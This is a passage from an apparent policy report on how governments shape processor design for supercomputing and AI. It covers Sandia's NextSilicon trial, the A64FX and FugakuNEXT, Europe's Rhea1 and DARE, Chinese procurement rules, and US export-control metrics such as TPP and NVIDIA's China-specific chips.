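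NextSilicon's Maverick-2 accelerator supports FP64 and works differently from a GPU. A conventional processor fetches the inputs for each instruction, does the calculation and stores the result. Maverick-2 has a grid of arithmetic units that the software sets up for each program. To calculate (*a* + *b*) × *c*, it can set one unit to add and the next to multiply, and pass the sum directly between them. This saves time and energy in programs that would otherwise spend much of both moving data.

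Such chips are hard to program. NextSilicon tries to solve this with a compiler that runs the program on an ordinary CPU, records the sequence of operations, and lays them out on the grid. The company says existing code in C, Python, Fortran or CUDA needs no rewriting, according to a Register article reposted by SoylentNews.

Sandia's prototype, Spectra, came online on 1 November 2025, the Albuquerque Journal reports. It has 64 nodes and 128 dual-die accelerators. Spectra passed its acceptance tests in May 2026, according to NextSilicon's *Spectra Supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories Achieves Full System Acceptance* (2026). The tests included HPCG, the benchmark with irregular memory use, as well as LAMMPS, which simulates the movement of atoms, and SPARTA, which simulates thin gases.

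James Laros, who leads Vanguard, said that Spectra had run every program Sandia specified and met the criteria for this phase. The test was modest, because Sandia National Laboratories' *Not the largest supercomputer, but maybe the most interesting* reports that he had already confirmed that Spectra could run the same three programs on its first day. The acceptance announcement gave no speeds. ServerNews' *LANL испытает ускорители Maverick-2* (2026) reports that NextSilicon's own tests put one chip at 600 billion calculations a second on HPCG, similar to a modern GPU at half the power. If independent tests confirm this, the chip would suit programs held up by waiting for memory, for which peak FP64 figures are a poor guide to performance.

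Sandia was due to decide in autumn 2026 whether to try problems closer to its weapons work, but does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. Los Alamos has begun a smaller trial, for which NextSilicon delivered four accelerators to the laboratory's Darwin testbed in November. Staff there will run simulation codes that combine several kinds of physics. Los Alamos can find faults, work with the company to fix them and influence what later chips can do, according to ServerNews. As a start-up with few large customers, NextSilicon has good reason to listen, but neither laboratory has named a feature that the company changed at its request.

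Vanguard's first machine, Astra, was the world's fastest supercomputer with Arm processors in 2018, when such processors were used mainly in phones and other small devices. Astra showed that Arm compilers and mathematical libraries, which were untested at this scale, could support large simulations. After this successful trial, Los Alamos installed Venado, a full-size machine that partly uses Arm processors, in 2024. If NextSilicon's processors took as long to get from prototype to full-size machine, that machine would be ready in about 2031.

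NextSilicon may find it harder to last that long. Arm's designs already sold in huge numbers, so their development didn't depend on the laboratories. NextSilicon says it has dozens of customer sites, but it concentrates on scientific computing. The $303 million it has raised is less than half the estimated $725 million cost of designing one 2-nanometre chip. Unless it finds many more commercial customers, the NNSA may have to help pay for its next generation of chips as well as test them.

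## What happens when a state pays for a chip of its own?

If a laboratory can't find a vendor willing to make the processor it needs, its government can pay for a new one. Japan did this for Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2020, and is now developing its successor with NVIDIA. The European Union has funded a server processor since 2018 but relies on American GPUs for its largest supercomputers. China funds its chip industry and steers public bodies and companies towards domestic products.

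### How RIKEN and Fujitsu designed the A64FX

The public research institute RIKEN runs Japan's flagship supercomputer, Fugaku. RIKEN's project to replace the previous machine, the K computer, began in 2014 and ended in March 2021, when Fugaku opened to public users. The project cost about 130 billion yen, of which the state paid about 110 billion (roughly $1 billion). The cost included a new processor, the A64FX, which RIKEN designed with Fujitsu.

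*Supercomputer Fugaku* (Sato, 2021) lists three targets for the machine. It had to draw no more than 30 to 40 megawatts, run some programs more than 100 times as fast as the K computer, and be easy for many kinds of scientist to use.

Matsuoka (2022), in *Towards FugakuNEXT*, explains how the designers turned these targets into a chip. They picked one "target application" from each of nine priority areas, which ranged from drug discovery to the basic laws of physics, and then repeated four steps:

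1. Choose a set of design parameters, such as the number of cores, the size of the caches and the type of memory.
2. Tune the target applications for a chip with those parameters.
3. Estimate how long each application would take.
4. Find out what was slowing it down, and change the parameters.

The estimates started from measurements on an earlier Fujitsu supercomputer, the FX100. RIKEN also built a simulator that modeled the chip one clock cycle at a time, but it was too slow for anything but short pieces of code. Fujitsu had a more exact simulator, which it kept private. Shimizu (2020), which describes the same loop from Fujitsu's side, dates it to around 2015, when almost anything in the design could still be changed.

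One important parameter was vector length, the amount of data that a single instruction can process. Fujitsu wanted to use Arm's instruction set, but Arm's vectors were 128 bits long, enough for two FP64 numbers. Other HPC processors had moved to 256 or 512 bits, and Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku CPU A64FX Realizing High Performance, High-Density Packaging* (2020) calls 128 bits unsuitable. Fujitsu therefore became Arm's lead partner in designing the Scalable Vector Extension (SVE), which lets each chipmaker choose a length between 128 and 2,048 bits. The same compiled program runs at any of these lengths.

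RIKEN's researchers tested vector length by comparing two 512-bit units with a single 1,024-bit unit, which has the same amount of arithmetic hardware. The longer vectors helped only if the chip had enough registers and its arithmetic units were partly idle. The A64FX uses 512-bit vectors, so each instruction handles eight FP64 numbers.

### What the A64FX gave up

The finished chip has 48 cores for calculation, in four groups of 12, and two or four more to run the operating system. Each group sits next to its own stack of fast memory. Together the stacks deliver 1,024 gigabytes a second, and the chip does about 3 trillion calculations a second (3 teraflops), so it can fetch a third of a byte for every calculation, five times as much as Frontier's accelerator can.

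In return, RIKEN and Fujitsu accepted simple cores and only 32 gigabytes of memory per chip. A modern core looks ahead in the program for instructions it can run while earlier ones wait for data. The A64FX core can track 128 instructions at a time and hold 24 pending writes to memory, compared with 224 and 56 for Intel's Skylake. Each core takes up 8.3 square millimetres, compared with Skylake's 26.9, though much of that difference comes from the A64FX's newer manufacturing process. The simple cores often stall on loops with complicated calculations.

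The design worked well for the target applications. A molecular simulation called GENESIS ran 131 times as fast as on K, and a weather forecasting program ran 127 times as fast. The other seven ran about 30 to 70 times as fast, and the average for all nine was about 70. Part of the speedup came from better software. According to RIKEN (2025), the new hardware was about 40 times as fast as K's, and rewriting the applications sped them up by roughly another factor of three.

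Fugaku also stayed within its power limit. It peaked at about 35 megawatts and averaged 18.

The results were much more uneven on programs that the designers hadn't used. Matsuoka compared 144 Fugaku cores, or three chips, with two Intel server processors on nine standard benchmarks. The Fugaku chips were nearly seven times as fast on a benchmark that depends on memory bandwidth, but less than a fifth as fast on another. Over the whole set, the three Fugaku chips were 7% faster than the two Intel processors.

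Matsuoka calls this "overfitting", the machine-learning term for a model that fits its training examples too closely. Nine programs can't represent everything that scientists will run, and companies such as Intel design for a much wider range. He calls it one of the field's "myths" that co-design with proxy applications is the best way to design an exascale machine. His criticism is worth taking seriously because he directs the centre that runs Fugaku. It also applies to the DOE's use of proxies, but the damage there was limited because AMD and Intel had to satisfy commercial customers too.

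The same weakness appears in AI. The designers didn't consider machine learning at first and added 16-bit arithmetic only at the very last stage of the project. RIKEN could get such a late change because it was the main customer and no other product's schedule depended on the chip. But the design, based on the science programs of 2014, had no large matrix units like those NVIDIA began selling in 2017.

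### Few other buyers

Fujitsu also offered the A64FX to other customers, in its FX700 server. Customers in Japan could order as few as two nodes, while those overseas had to order at least 128, according to Fujitsu (2023). *A Further Study of Linux Kernel Hugepages on A64FX with FLASH* (2023) describes Ookami, an A64FX test machine in New York State with 176 nodes. Fugaku has 158,976, about 900 times as many.

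Until 2026 Fujitsu used its advanced chips mainly in its own products and supplied few to outsiders, according to VietnamPlus' *Fujitsu xuất khẩu chip AI cho công nghệ siêu máy tính*. The Japanese state therefore paid for nearly all of the A64FX's development and could spread the cost over only one large machine.

The vector instructions, SVE, spread much further than the chip. Fujitsu did not keep them for itself, and Arm licenses them to its other customers. Processors from Amazon and NVIDIA use them. Arm would probably have lengthened its vectors eventually, but Fujitsu was a partner with a definite product and a deadline. SVE may be Fugaku's largest effect on commercial chips.

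### Why FugakuNEXT uses NVIDIA's GPUs

Fugaku had fallen to seventh place in the world by November 2025. RIKEN has given up the all-Japanese processor for Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, which is due around 2030. Fujitsu is designing its CPU, called MONAKA-X, and NVIDIA is designing its GPUs. News On Japan's *Fugaku NEXT* describes this as a change from "made in Japan" to "made with Japan". The development budget is more than 110 billion yen (about $740 million), according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPUs and Fujitsu Arm CPUs will power Japan's next*.

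RIKEN wants applications to run up to 100 times as fast as on its Fugaku supercomputer without using more than about 40 megawatts. Chips no longer improve quickly enough for a general-purpose processor to do that. RIKEN expects the new hardware to speed applications up just over 5 times, and better software to speed them up a further 10 to 20 times, partly through the Ozaki scheme.

Software was the other reason FugakuNEXT did not use a new Japanese accelerator. RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System “FugakuNEXT”* (2026) required an accelerator that had an established set of programming tools and was already widely available, so that scientists could adapt their programs years before the machine opened. A new chip could not have met either condition, however good its circuits were.

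Early performance targets show how much Japan is handing over. RIKEN (2025) divided them between the two kinds of processor:

| Minimum target | CPUs | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 vector speed | 48 petaflops | 3,000 petaflops |
| 16-bit matrix speed | 1,500 petaflops | 150,000 petaflops |
| 8-bit matrix speed | 3,000 petaflops | 300,000 petaflops |
| Main memory | 10 pebibytes | 10 pebibytes |

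Fujitsu's chips would supply less than 2% of the FP64 speed and about 1% of the rest. But RIKEN requires them to run existing Fugaku programs without recompiling, and they will handle work that GPUs are poorly suited to, such as preparing data and running code with many branches.

The FP64 target would also be hard for NVIDIA to meet. The targets are based on at least 3,400 nodes, and the basic design has four GPUs in each. If RIKEN installed the minimum of 13,600 GPUs, each would need about 220 teraflops of FP64 vector speed, nearly seven times as much as NVIDIA's Rubin provides. RIKEN could install more GPUs, but it would need about 91,000 Rubin GPUs, far more than 40 megawatts could power. Unless NVIDIA greatly increases native FP64 speed in a later generation, RIKEN will have to lower the target or count emulated arithmetic towards it.

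RIKEN's planners noted that if NVIDIA's GPU turned out to support only very low precision, the vector units in MONAKA-X could be a strong safeguard. They couldn't judge how much they needed that safeguard because they didn't yet know the GPU's specifications.

### What NVIDIA is designing jointly

RIKEN chose Fujitsu and NVIDIA through a public call and worked with both on the basic design until February 2026. By then the three had picked their preferred options for the CPU and its link to the GPU, but most decisions about the GPU were still open.

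| Decision | State in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| CPU cores, vector speed and memory | Preferred options chosen |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Preferred option chosen |
| GPU memory technology | Due by the end of 2026, with details changing until 2028 |
| Whether to add CPU nodes with extra memory | Due by March 2027 |
| GPU arithmetic | Due by mid-2027, with few changes afterwards |
| Networks between GPUs and between nodes | Due by December 2027 |

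The clearest joint engineering is on the link between the two processors, which uses NVIDIA's NVLink-C2C and keeps the CPU's and GPU's cached copies of data consistent. The engineers worked out how many GPUs to attach to each node, how to match NVIDIA's protocol to the one inside MONAKA-X, and where to put the connections on the chip and its package. Fujitsu seems to be doing most of the adapting, because the specification requires the link to comply with NVIDIA's existing standard.

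RIKEN still has a chance to influence the GPU itself. Before the decision in mid-2027, it plans to study how to balance vector and matrix units, and the different precisions. That is early enough for NVIDIA to change the circuits for a machine due around 2030. But NVIDIA draws up the options, and it will consider its own product requirements and schedule when choosing among memory designs.

NVIDIA offered two ways to group the GPUs, in sets of 72 or sets of 4, both based on systems it already sells. RIKEN's analysis favoured 72 because a group of that size would cover about half of the jobs on Fugaku. If FugakuNEXT uses groups of 72, that will be little evidence of RIKEN's influence, since NVIDIA was already selling them.

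RIKEN's own records may be its best argument for a different GPU. RIKEN examined 3.1 million jobs that ran for at least an hour on Fugaku in fiscal 2024. Only 734 of them used more than 30% of the processor's peak speed, and 93 used more than half. Nearly all the others would have gained more from faster memory or communication than from more arithmetic units. This evidence is far broader than the nine target applications that shaped the A64FX. However, it describes programs that scientists had already adapted to Fugaku, and the programs of 2030 may be quite different.

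Scientists also need to be careful not to ask for more memory than they need. In a survey, most developers said that 128 to 256 gigabytes per GPU would be enough, while job records suggested that running even half of the jobs would take 730. RIKEN suspects that both figures are too high, because a program can keep much of its data in the CPU's memory and use the GPU's memory only for what the current calculation needs.

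Partnering with a foreign vendor created legal work that Fugaku's all-Japanese project had mostly avoided. RIKEN sent NVIDIA six software applications for early testing. It had to check any that were not open source under Japan's security export rules before disclosing them to an overseas company, and it prepared reviews for three, including an earthquake simulation. The proposed research agreement would let each party keep what it already owned and let all parties use and sell what they developed together. Under those terms, NVIDIA could use improvements to Japanese science software to sell GPUs elsewhere.

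### The memorandum with Argonne

In January 2026, RIKEN, Fujitsu and NVIDIA signed a memorandum of understanding with Argonne National Laboratory. According to RIKEN (2026), the areas of cooperation include "defining and prototyping next-generation compute architectures" for simulation and AI, as well as complete systems, shared software, robot laboratories and quantum computing.

RIKEN's announcement includes no sum of money, plan for a particular chip or commitment to buy anything. RIKEN and Argonne had already been cooperating on AI for science since April 2024, but the two public laboratories can now discuss future architectures with the same two vendors. If both ask NVIDIA for the same feature, NVIDIA can expect a larger public market for that feature, which means a larger *Q* in the earlier calculation.

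NVIDIA and RIKEN plan to decide on the GPU's arithmetic about 17 months after the signing. A joint request would have to reach NVIDIA well before then to affect FugakuNEXT, though one that came too late for it could still influence later chips.

In June, the US Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) set out a plan for each country to invest $500 million over five years, if their legislatures provide the money. It would fund joint research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and more computing infrastructure. The announcement doesn't mention processor design, though shared programs and machines could make it easier for the two countries to agree on what they need from a chip.

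### Fujitsu's attempt to sell to everyone

Fujitsu has changed its own processors too. MONAKA, the predecessor of MONAKA-X, is a 144-core CPU for ordinary data centres, developed with a public subsidy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it has 256-bit vectors, half as long as those of the A64FX. It uses standard DDR5 memory instead of the A64FX's costly stacked memory. These changes make it cheaper and more flexible, but less suited to simulations that need a lot of memory bandwidth.

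Fujitsu (2026) announced worldwide sales from November 2026, including sales of the bare processor to cloud companies and server makers. It has a supply contract with the American server maker Supermicro and hopes to sell 250 billion yen (about $1.6 billion) of CPUs to outside customers by fiscal 2030. NVIDIA's data-centre business has that much revenue in less than a day and a half, but reaching the goal would give Fujitsu far more outside customers than the A64FX had.

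MONAKA-X should follow in fiscal 2029, and another version in 2031, according to Mynavi News' *富士通、国産CPU「MONAKA」を11月発売* (2026). Taiwan's TSMC makes MONAKA, but Fujitsu's president, Takahito Tokita, wants Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese start-up, to make the 1.4-nanometre MONAKA-X. That would give Japan more control over manufacturing, but FugakuNEXT would then depend on a new company's most advanced process, with at most a year between the chip's planned launch and the machine's opening.

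### Europe: Rhea and DARE

Europe started from a weaker position than Japan because none of its companies made large server processors. In December 2018 the EU launched the European Processor Initiative (EPI), a consortium of companies, universities and laboratories. It received €80 million for its first phase and €70 million for a second, which began in 2022. SiPearl, a French start-up founded in 2019, took on the main processor, Rhea. Other partners worked on accelerators based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without paying for a licence.

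Early plans had Rhea ready in 2021 or 2022, in time for a European exascale machine in 2023. SiPearl sent the design to TSMC only in July 2025, when it expected samples in early 2026. The chip, called Rhea1, has 80 cores licensed from Arm and four stacks of fast memory beside them. Amazon had been renting out processors with the same type of core since 2022. The cores use SVE, so Europe's processor benefits from the work Fujitsu did with Arm for Fugaku.

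Lack of money probably explains part of the delay. The EPI's €150 million was about a third of the 2018 estimate for designing a single 5-nanometre chip, and it had to cover dozens of partners and several chips. SiPearl raised another €130 million from public and private investors, but completed that round only in the month it announced tape-out. SiPearl was also a new company designing its first chip, whereas Fujitsu had made supercomputer processors for decades.

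The delay did little harm to JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer, which opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 NVIDIA processors. Its planners had put Rhea1 in a separate section of about 1,300 nodes, which would add only about half a percent to the machine's speed, so JUPITER could open without it. By contrast, Argonne's Aurora depended entirely on a processor that Intel delivered late. However, an order as small as JUPITER's pays for very little development at SiPearl.

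The EPI's RISC-V partners produced a working test chip in 2021, using a 22-nanometre process that was already old. A larger project, Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe (DARE), began in March 2025 with €240 million for its first three years. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates 38 partners, who plan to develop three chiplets: a general processor, a vector accelerator for simulation and a processor for running AI models.

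With an open instruction set, Europe doesn't need Arm's permission to change a core or add instructions. It still has to design a fast core, write compilers and libraries, and find a factory, and the most advanced factories are in Asia. If DARE divided its money equally among its chiplets, each would get €80 million. That is a little more than some start-ups have spent on complete chips in an older process, but far less than a leading vendor spends on one generation of chips. DARE could plausibly produce useful chips for particular tasks, but it is unlikely to match NVIDIA's or AMD's main accelerators by 2030.

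### Why Alice Recoque uses AMD's GPUs

Europe's second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, will be in France and cost about €550 million, including five years of operation. When the European buyers signed the contract in November 2025, no European accelerator was close to production. They chose a bid from AMD and the French computer maker Eviden, with AMD's MI430X as the GPU. The chip supports FP64 natively, which suits a machine meant for both simulation and AI.

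The buyers could set requirements for speed, energy use, security and software, and favour European technology in the rest of the machine. Eviden, a European company, supplies the racks, the cooling and its own BXI network, which carries data between the nodes. It can later use the experience it gains with other processors.

The European buyers had much less say over the GPU. Three weeks before they signed, the DOE had announced that Oak Ridge's Discovery would use the same chip, so AMD was already developing it. European laboratories may have influenced the design in confidential talks during the tender, and a second large order gave AMD more reason to finish the chip. But neither AMD nor the buyers has named a circuit that Europe asked for.

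Using a vendor's chip can also bring improvements that nobody in government requested. In January, *AMD MI430X* (Lockwood, 2026) listed the chip's memory bandwidth as 19.6 terabytes a second. The figure later rose to 23.3, the same as AMD's commercial AI chip. Rhea1's designers would have had to pay for an upgrade like that themselves.

### China: choosing the seller

China has paid for its own processors in much the same way as Japan. Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2016 to 2018, used the SW26010, a chip developed by a state research centre. The chip did about 3 teraflops, like the A64FX, but its memory delivered only about 136 gigabytes a second, less than a seventh of the A64FX's rate. A state that controls a whole design can still get an unbalanced chip if it lacks a good source of advanced memory. China still builds very large machines, and its LineShine was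 the world's fastest supercomputer in both June and November 2026.

For commercial AI chips, the Chinese government relies more on funding the industry and pressuring buyers. The third phase of its national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), mainly for factories, equipment and materials. This lowers the cost of making chips in China but doesn't determine design choices, such as how many matrix units Huawei puts on a chip.

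China's purchasing rules first covered ordinary computers. From late 2023, government bodies had to favour processors on an official list of "safe and reliable" products, which at first contained only Chinese designs. Officials added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to a procurement list in 2025, the Financial Times reported that December. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Some local governments also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which are less energy-efficient than NVIDIA's.

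The pressure on private companies was less formal. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and in September it told large technology companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip, according to the Financial Times. But in January 2026 Reuters reported that China had approved the first imports of NVIDIA's more powerful H200 for a few large companies. Officials seem to have wanted to guarantee demand for domestic chips without leaving China's AI developers too far behind.

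Under these measures, a state-funded data centre that would have bought from NVIDIA has to buy from Huawei, Cambricon or another Chinese company. The rules give those companies a larger *Q* in the earlier calculation, and probably a larger profit per chip because they face less competition. But the government attaches very few technical conditions to the sale. A Chinese chip qualifies because of its origin, whether or not it has FP64 units or a new number format.

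The effects on design are mostly indirect. Huawei cannot use TSMC's newest processes because of American export controls, so it makes up for slower chips by linking many together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them, compared with 72 GPUs in NVIDIA's standard rack. Huawei has also developed its own stacked memory. It made both choices because of shortages it would face even without the purchasing rules, although guaranteed sales help pay for the work.

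Number formats give some evidence of how Chinese designs are starting to differ. Huawei has its own 8-bit format, HiF8. The review *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* describes it as proprietary and patented, and as lacking the mathematical analysis that scientists would want before trusting it in a simulation. In August 2025 the AI company DeepSeek said that it had trained a model with a different 8-bit format, intended for the next generation of Chinese chips. This is co-design between companies that make chips and companies that use them. The government's contribution is to make model developers more likely to use Chinese hardware at all.

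By late 2026, Huawei had published a roadmap with a new generation of chips almost every year: two versions of the Ascend 950 in 2026, the second in the last quarter, then the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028. Assured buyers help Huawei keep up that pace, but they also reduce the penalty for a mediocre chip, since customers who have to buy domestic chips can't easily go back to NVIDIA. Competition among Chinese chipmakers limits the risk of mediocre chips, as long as the government doesn't choose a single winner.

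### Control against keeping pace

| Case | Public cost | State's control over the design | Performance | Date | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A64FX in Fugaku | About 110 billion yen, including the machine | Nearly the whole processor | First in the world in 2020, seventh by late 2025 | Opened in 2021 | Very few |
| FugakuNEXT | Over 110 billion yen | Strong for the CPU, limited for the GPU | Target of over five times Fugaku's hardware speed | Around 2030 | Fujitsu and NVIDIA both sell widely |
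| Rhea1 | Part of €150 million, plus public investment in SiPearl | Choice and arrangement of licensed cores | Same type of core as a 2022 Amazon chip | Taped out in 2025, about three years after its planned launch | SiPearl also seeks commercial buyers |
| Alice Recoque | About €550 million, with five years of operation | Network and system, very little of the GPU | Over one exaflop planned | GPU due in 2027 | Other public supercomputers |
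| Chinese purchasing rules | Subsidies, plus higher costs for buyers | Origin of the chip, few features | Below NVIDIA's best | On sale | A large home market |

Japan had the most control with the A64FX, and it got a chip that suited its scientists better than anything on the market. It could not keep that lead because it paid for a new flagship processor only about once a decade, while commercial vendors now release one every year. FugakuNEXT gets most of its speed from a GPU that NVIDIA would develop anyway, but RIKEN has to choose from the options NVIDIA offers.

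The CPU is still worth having because Japan keeps engineers who can design an advanced processor, and scientists keep a machine that runs their old programs even if NVIDIA drops something they need. A state that owns a design team can also continue a product line that a vendor would cancel, as Intel cancelled the line of GPUs used in Aurora. Europe is paying for similar protection with Rhea and DARE, but it has spread so little money over so many partners that it may not have a competitive chip when it needs one.

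Outside sales are the cheapest way to keep such a team working between flagship machines, but they reduce the state's control. Fujitsu has already shortened its vectors and dropped stacked memory to make MONAKA attractive to ordinary data centres. If Fujitsu meets its sales targets, RIKEN will be one customer among many for the chips that follow MONAKA-X, and may have to bargain with Fujitsu much as it now does with NVIDIA.

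## How do military uses and export controls affect chip design?

The American chipmakers that Japan and Europe now depend on also supply chips for the computers used to maintain the US nuclear stockpile. These chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Governments want the best chips for their own weapons laboratories and want to keep them from rival armed forces.

The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. Since then, simulation has been central to maintaining the nuclear stockpile, according to the National Academies. Republic World reports that Sandia's computers simulate, for example, how a hypersonic nuclear weapon would move through the atmosphere and what would happen if one warhead exploded near another. For more than a decade, this work has run on chips from companies such as NVIDIA and AMD.

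Technology that public money helped to develop can also reach foreign armed forces. AMD designed the MI300A for El Capitan, the supercomputer that NNSA uses to simulate US nuclear weapons, and made the MI300X, an AI chip, from almost the same parts. The MI325X is an MI300X with more and faster memory. In January 2026 the US government named it as a chip that companies could apply to sell to China, so a Chinese buyer could get a chip closely related to the one in El Capitan.

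The first broad American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, also covered supercomputers. According to KPMG (2022), they defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits (FP64) or 200 petaflops at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). At the speed AMD projects, about 350 MI430X chips would be enough to meet this definition.

### Secrecy, citizenship and foreign factories

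A weapons laboratory can't show a vendor its secret programs, so it relies on proxy applications, which makes faults harder to fix. Suppose a secret program runs at a fifth of the expected speed on a new chip. The vendor's engineers could trace the cause if they had the code. Instead, laboratory staff with security clearance have to find the slow part, write an unclassified program with the same problem and send that to the vendor. If they misjudge the cause, the vendor will fix the wrong thing.

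Few people can do this work. The National Academies found that security concerns limited whom NNSA's laboratories could hire from abroad and that too few US citizens were taking graduate degrees in the relevant subjects. Hardware co-design was among the hardest fields to recruit for.

American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. The controls on AI chips made an exception for this, but *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, asked companies what would happen if they had to get licences for such employees. Under the exception, a Chinese engineer in California could help design a chip that the company may not sell in China, but would be very unlikely to get access to the secret programs that a weapons laboratory runs on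 it.

Foreign suppliers can also take part, sometimes on special terms, as Arm did when it applied for its own patent waiver. Sandia tested NextSilicon's Israeli-designed chips in a machine built by an American company, Penguin Solutions, using general programs that revealed no secrets.

Avoiding foreign factories is harder. The National Academies found in 2023 that offshore companies, whose supplies might be at risk, did most chip manufacturing, and that American factories lagged behind. A laboratory that insisted on American-made chips at that time would have had to accept slower ones.

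### Do weapons laboratories have more weight with vendors?

Military work helps the DOE's laboratories obtain chips more than it helps them influence chip design. The DOE could invoke national security to get parts during the pandemic shortage, but Sandia's weapons work did not stop NVIDIA from removing nearly all FP64 from the B300. Supply is no longer secure either. Steve Monk, who manages Sandia's high-performance computing team, told Republic World in 2026 that he felt pressure from both the available chips and the supply chain, and found the future "a bit stressful".

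His colleague James Laros explained the NextSilicon tests by saying that Sandia's mission "is not optional". That may persuade Congress to pay for a machine, but it weakens Sandia in negotiations, because the vendor knows the laboratory has to buy something. A second supplier is therefore worth more to Sandia than to a customer who could wait a year.

Classified work could also make a vendor wary, because the vendor needs support staff with security clearances and receives less useful fault reports. The large companies show little sign of such wariness. NVIDIA advertises the Los Alamos machines, and AMD still promotes El Capitan. The burden might be heavier for a start-up with few American employees.

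Military concerns have changed NVIDIA's products much more through export law, which needs no partnership at all.

### Total processing performance

US officials measure an AI chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. TPP is therefore the speed on the chip's data sheet, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them. Vendors cannot use the higher speeds they advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip skips some of the zeros.

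The H100 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It does 8-bit operations twice as fast, but each has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. The H20, which NVIDIA made for China, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's.

Export controls can also cover scientific chips, because each FP64 operation adds eight times as much to a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as an 8-bit one. The MI430X's projected 288 teraflops of FP64 would give it a TPP of 18,432 even if it had no AI units. A laboratory that persuades a vendor to add a lot of FP64 may also make the chip harder to export.

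Officials have had to replace such formulas before. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the previous measure had not kept up with computer design, partly because it treated machines built from cheap standard processors as equal to specialised ones. The 2006 formula counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, but AI later made arithmetic on shorter numbers important for security again.

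A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get round, because a buyer could use several small chips instead of one large one. In October 2023 the bureau therefore added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres. The H100's die is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

| Tier in the 2023 rule | A data-centre chip is in it if |
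|---|---|
| Upper | TPP is at least 4,800, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 |
| Lower | TPP is 2,400 to 4,800 and density 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density 3.2 to 5.92 |

If NVIDIA cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit. But the density would still be 19.4, so all four would be in the upper tier. NVIDIA would have to cut it into ten chips to get each one below 1,600, the lowest TPP the table covers, and linking ten small chips loses much more speed and costs much more money than linking four.

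### NVIDIA's chips for China

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it passed both 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and 600 gigabytes a second over its links to other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so officials expected slow links to make a chip much less useful. NVIDIA made the A800 and H800 by keeping the speed of low-precision AI arithmetic and cutting the links to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800's FP64 performance also fell to about 1 teraflop, from the H100's 34.

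The bureau concluded within a year that chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It dropped the link limit, which brought both chips under the new rule. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, also needed a licence because its TPP of about 5,300 exceeded the limit of 4,800 for chips not meant for data centres. NVIDIA replaced it in China with the RTX 4090 D, which had 11% fewer cores and a TPP just under that limit.

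The H20 came even closer to the limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the lower tier's first limit, and its density of 2.9 is 9% below the second. NVIDIA used the H100's large die and disabled or slowed most of the arithmetic. The unused silicon still counts towards the chip's area, which lowers its density. A chip with the H20's TPP needs more than 740 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2, so an efficient smaller chip of the same speed would have needed clearance.

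The 2023 limits also left out memory. The H20's memory delivered 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, which made it good at running trained language models. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed an export licence too, and extended the requirement to other chips with similar memory or link speeds. NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed.

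| Chip for China | Limit NVIDIA designed around | Main change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022), H800 (2023) | Link speed | Links cut to 400 GB/s | Restricted in October 2023 |
| RTX 4090 D (2023) | TPP of 4,800 | 11% fewer cores | Sold as a games card |
| H20 (2024) | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 | Arithmetic cut by 85% | Licence required from April 2025 |
| RTX Pro 6000D (2025) | Memory speed of 1.4 TB/s | Ordinary graphics memory | China told large companies to stop buying it |
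| H200 (2026) | None | None | NVIDIA stopped shipments by November 2026 |

Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX Pro 6000D had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second. It also reported that NVIDIA was planning the B30A, which would have half the computing power of a B300. The administration never approved a Blackwell data-centre chip of this kind for China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

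NVIDIA made most of these changes late in the process described at the start, by disabling parts of a finished design or fitting cheaper memory. The limits affected its products for China much more than its main roadmap, which still went from the H100 to Blackwell and Rubin.

### The rules in late 2026

In January 2026 officials fitted the limit to existing chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case licences for China if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the MI325X's TPP at 20,800, about 1% below the limit.

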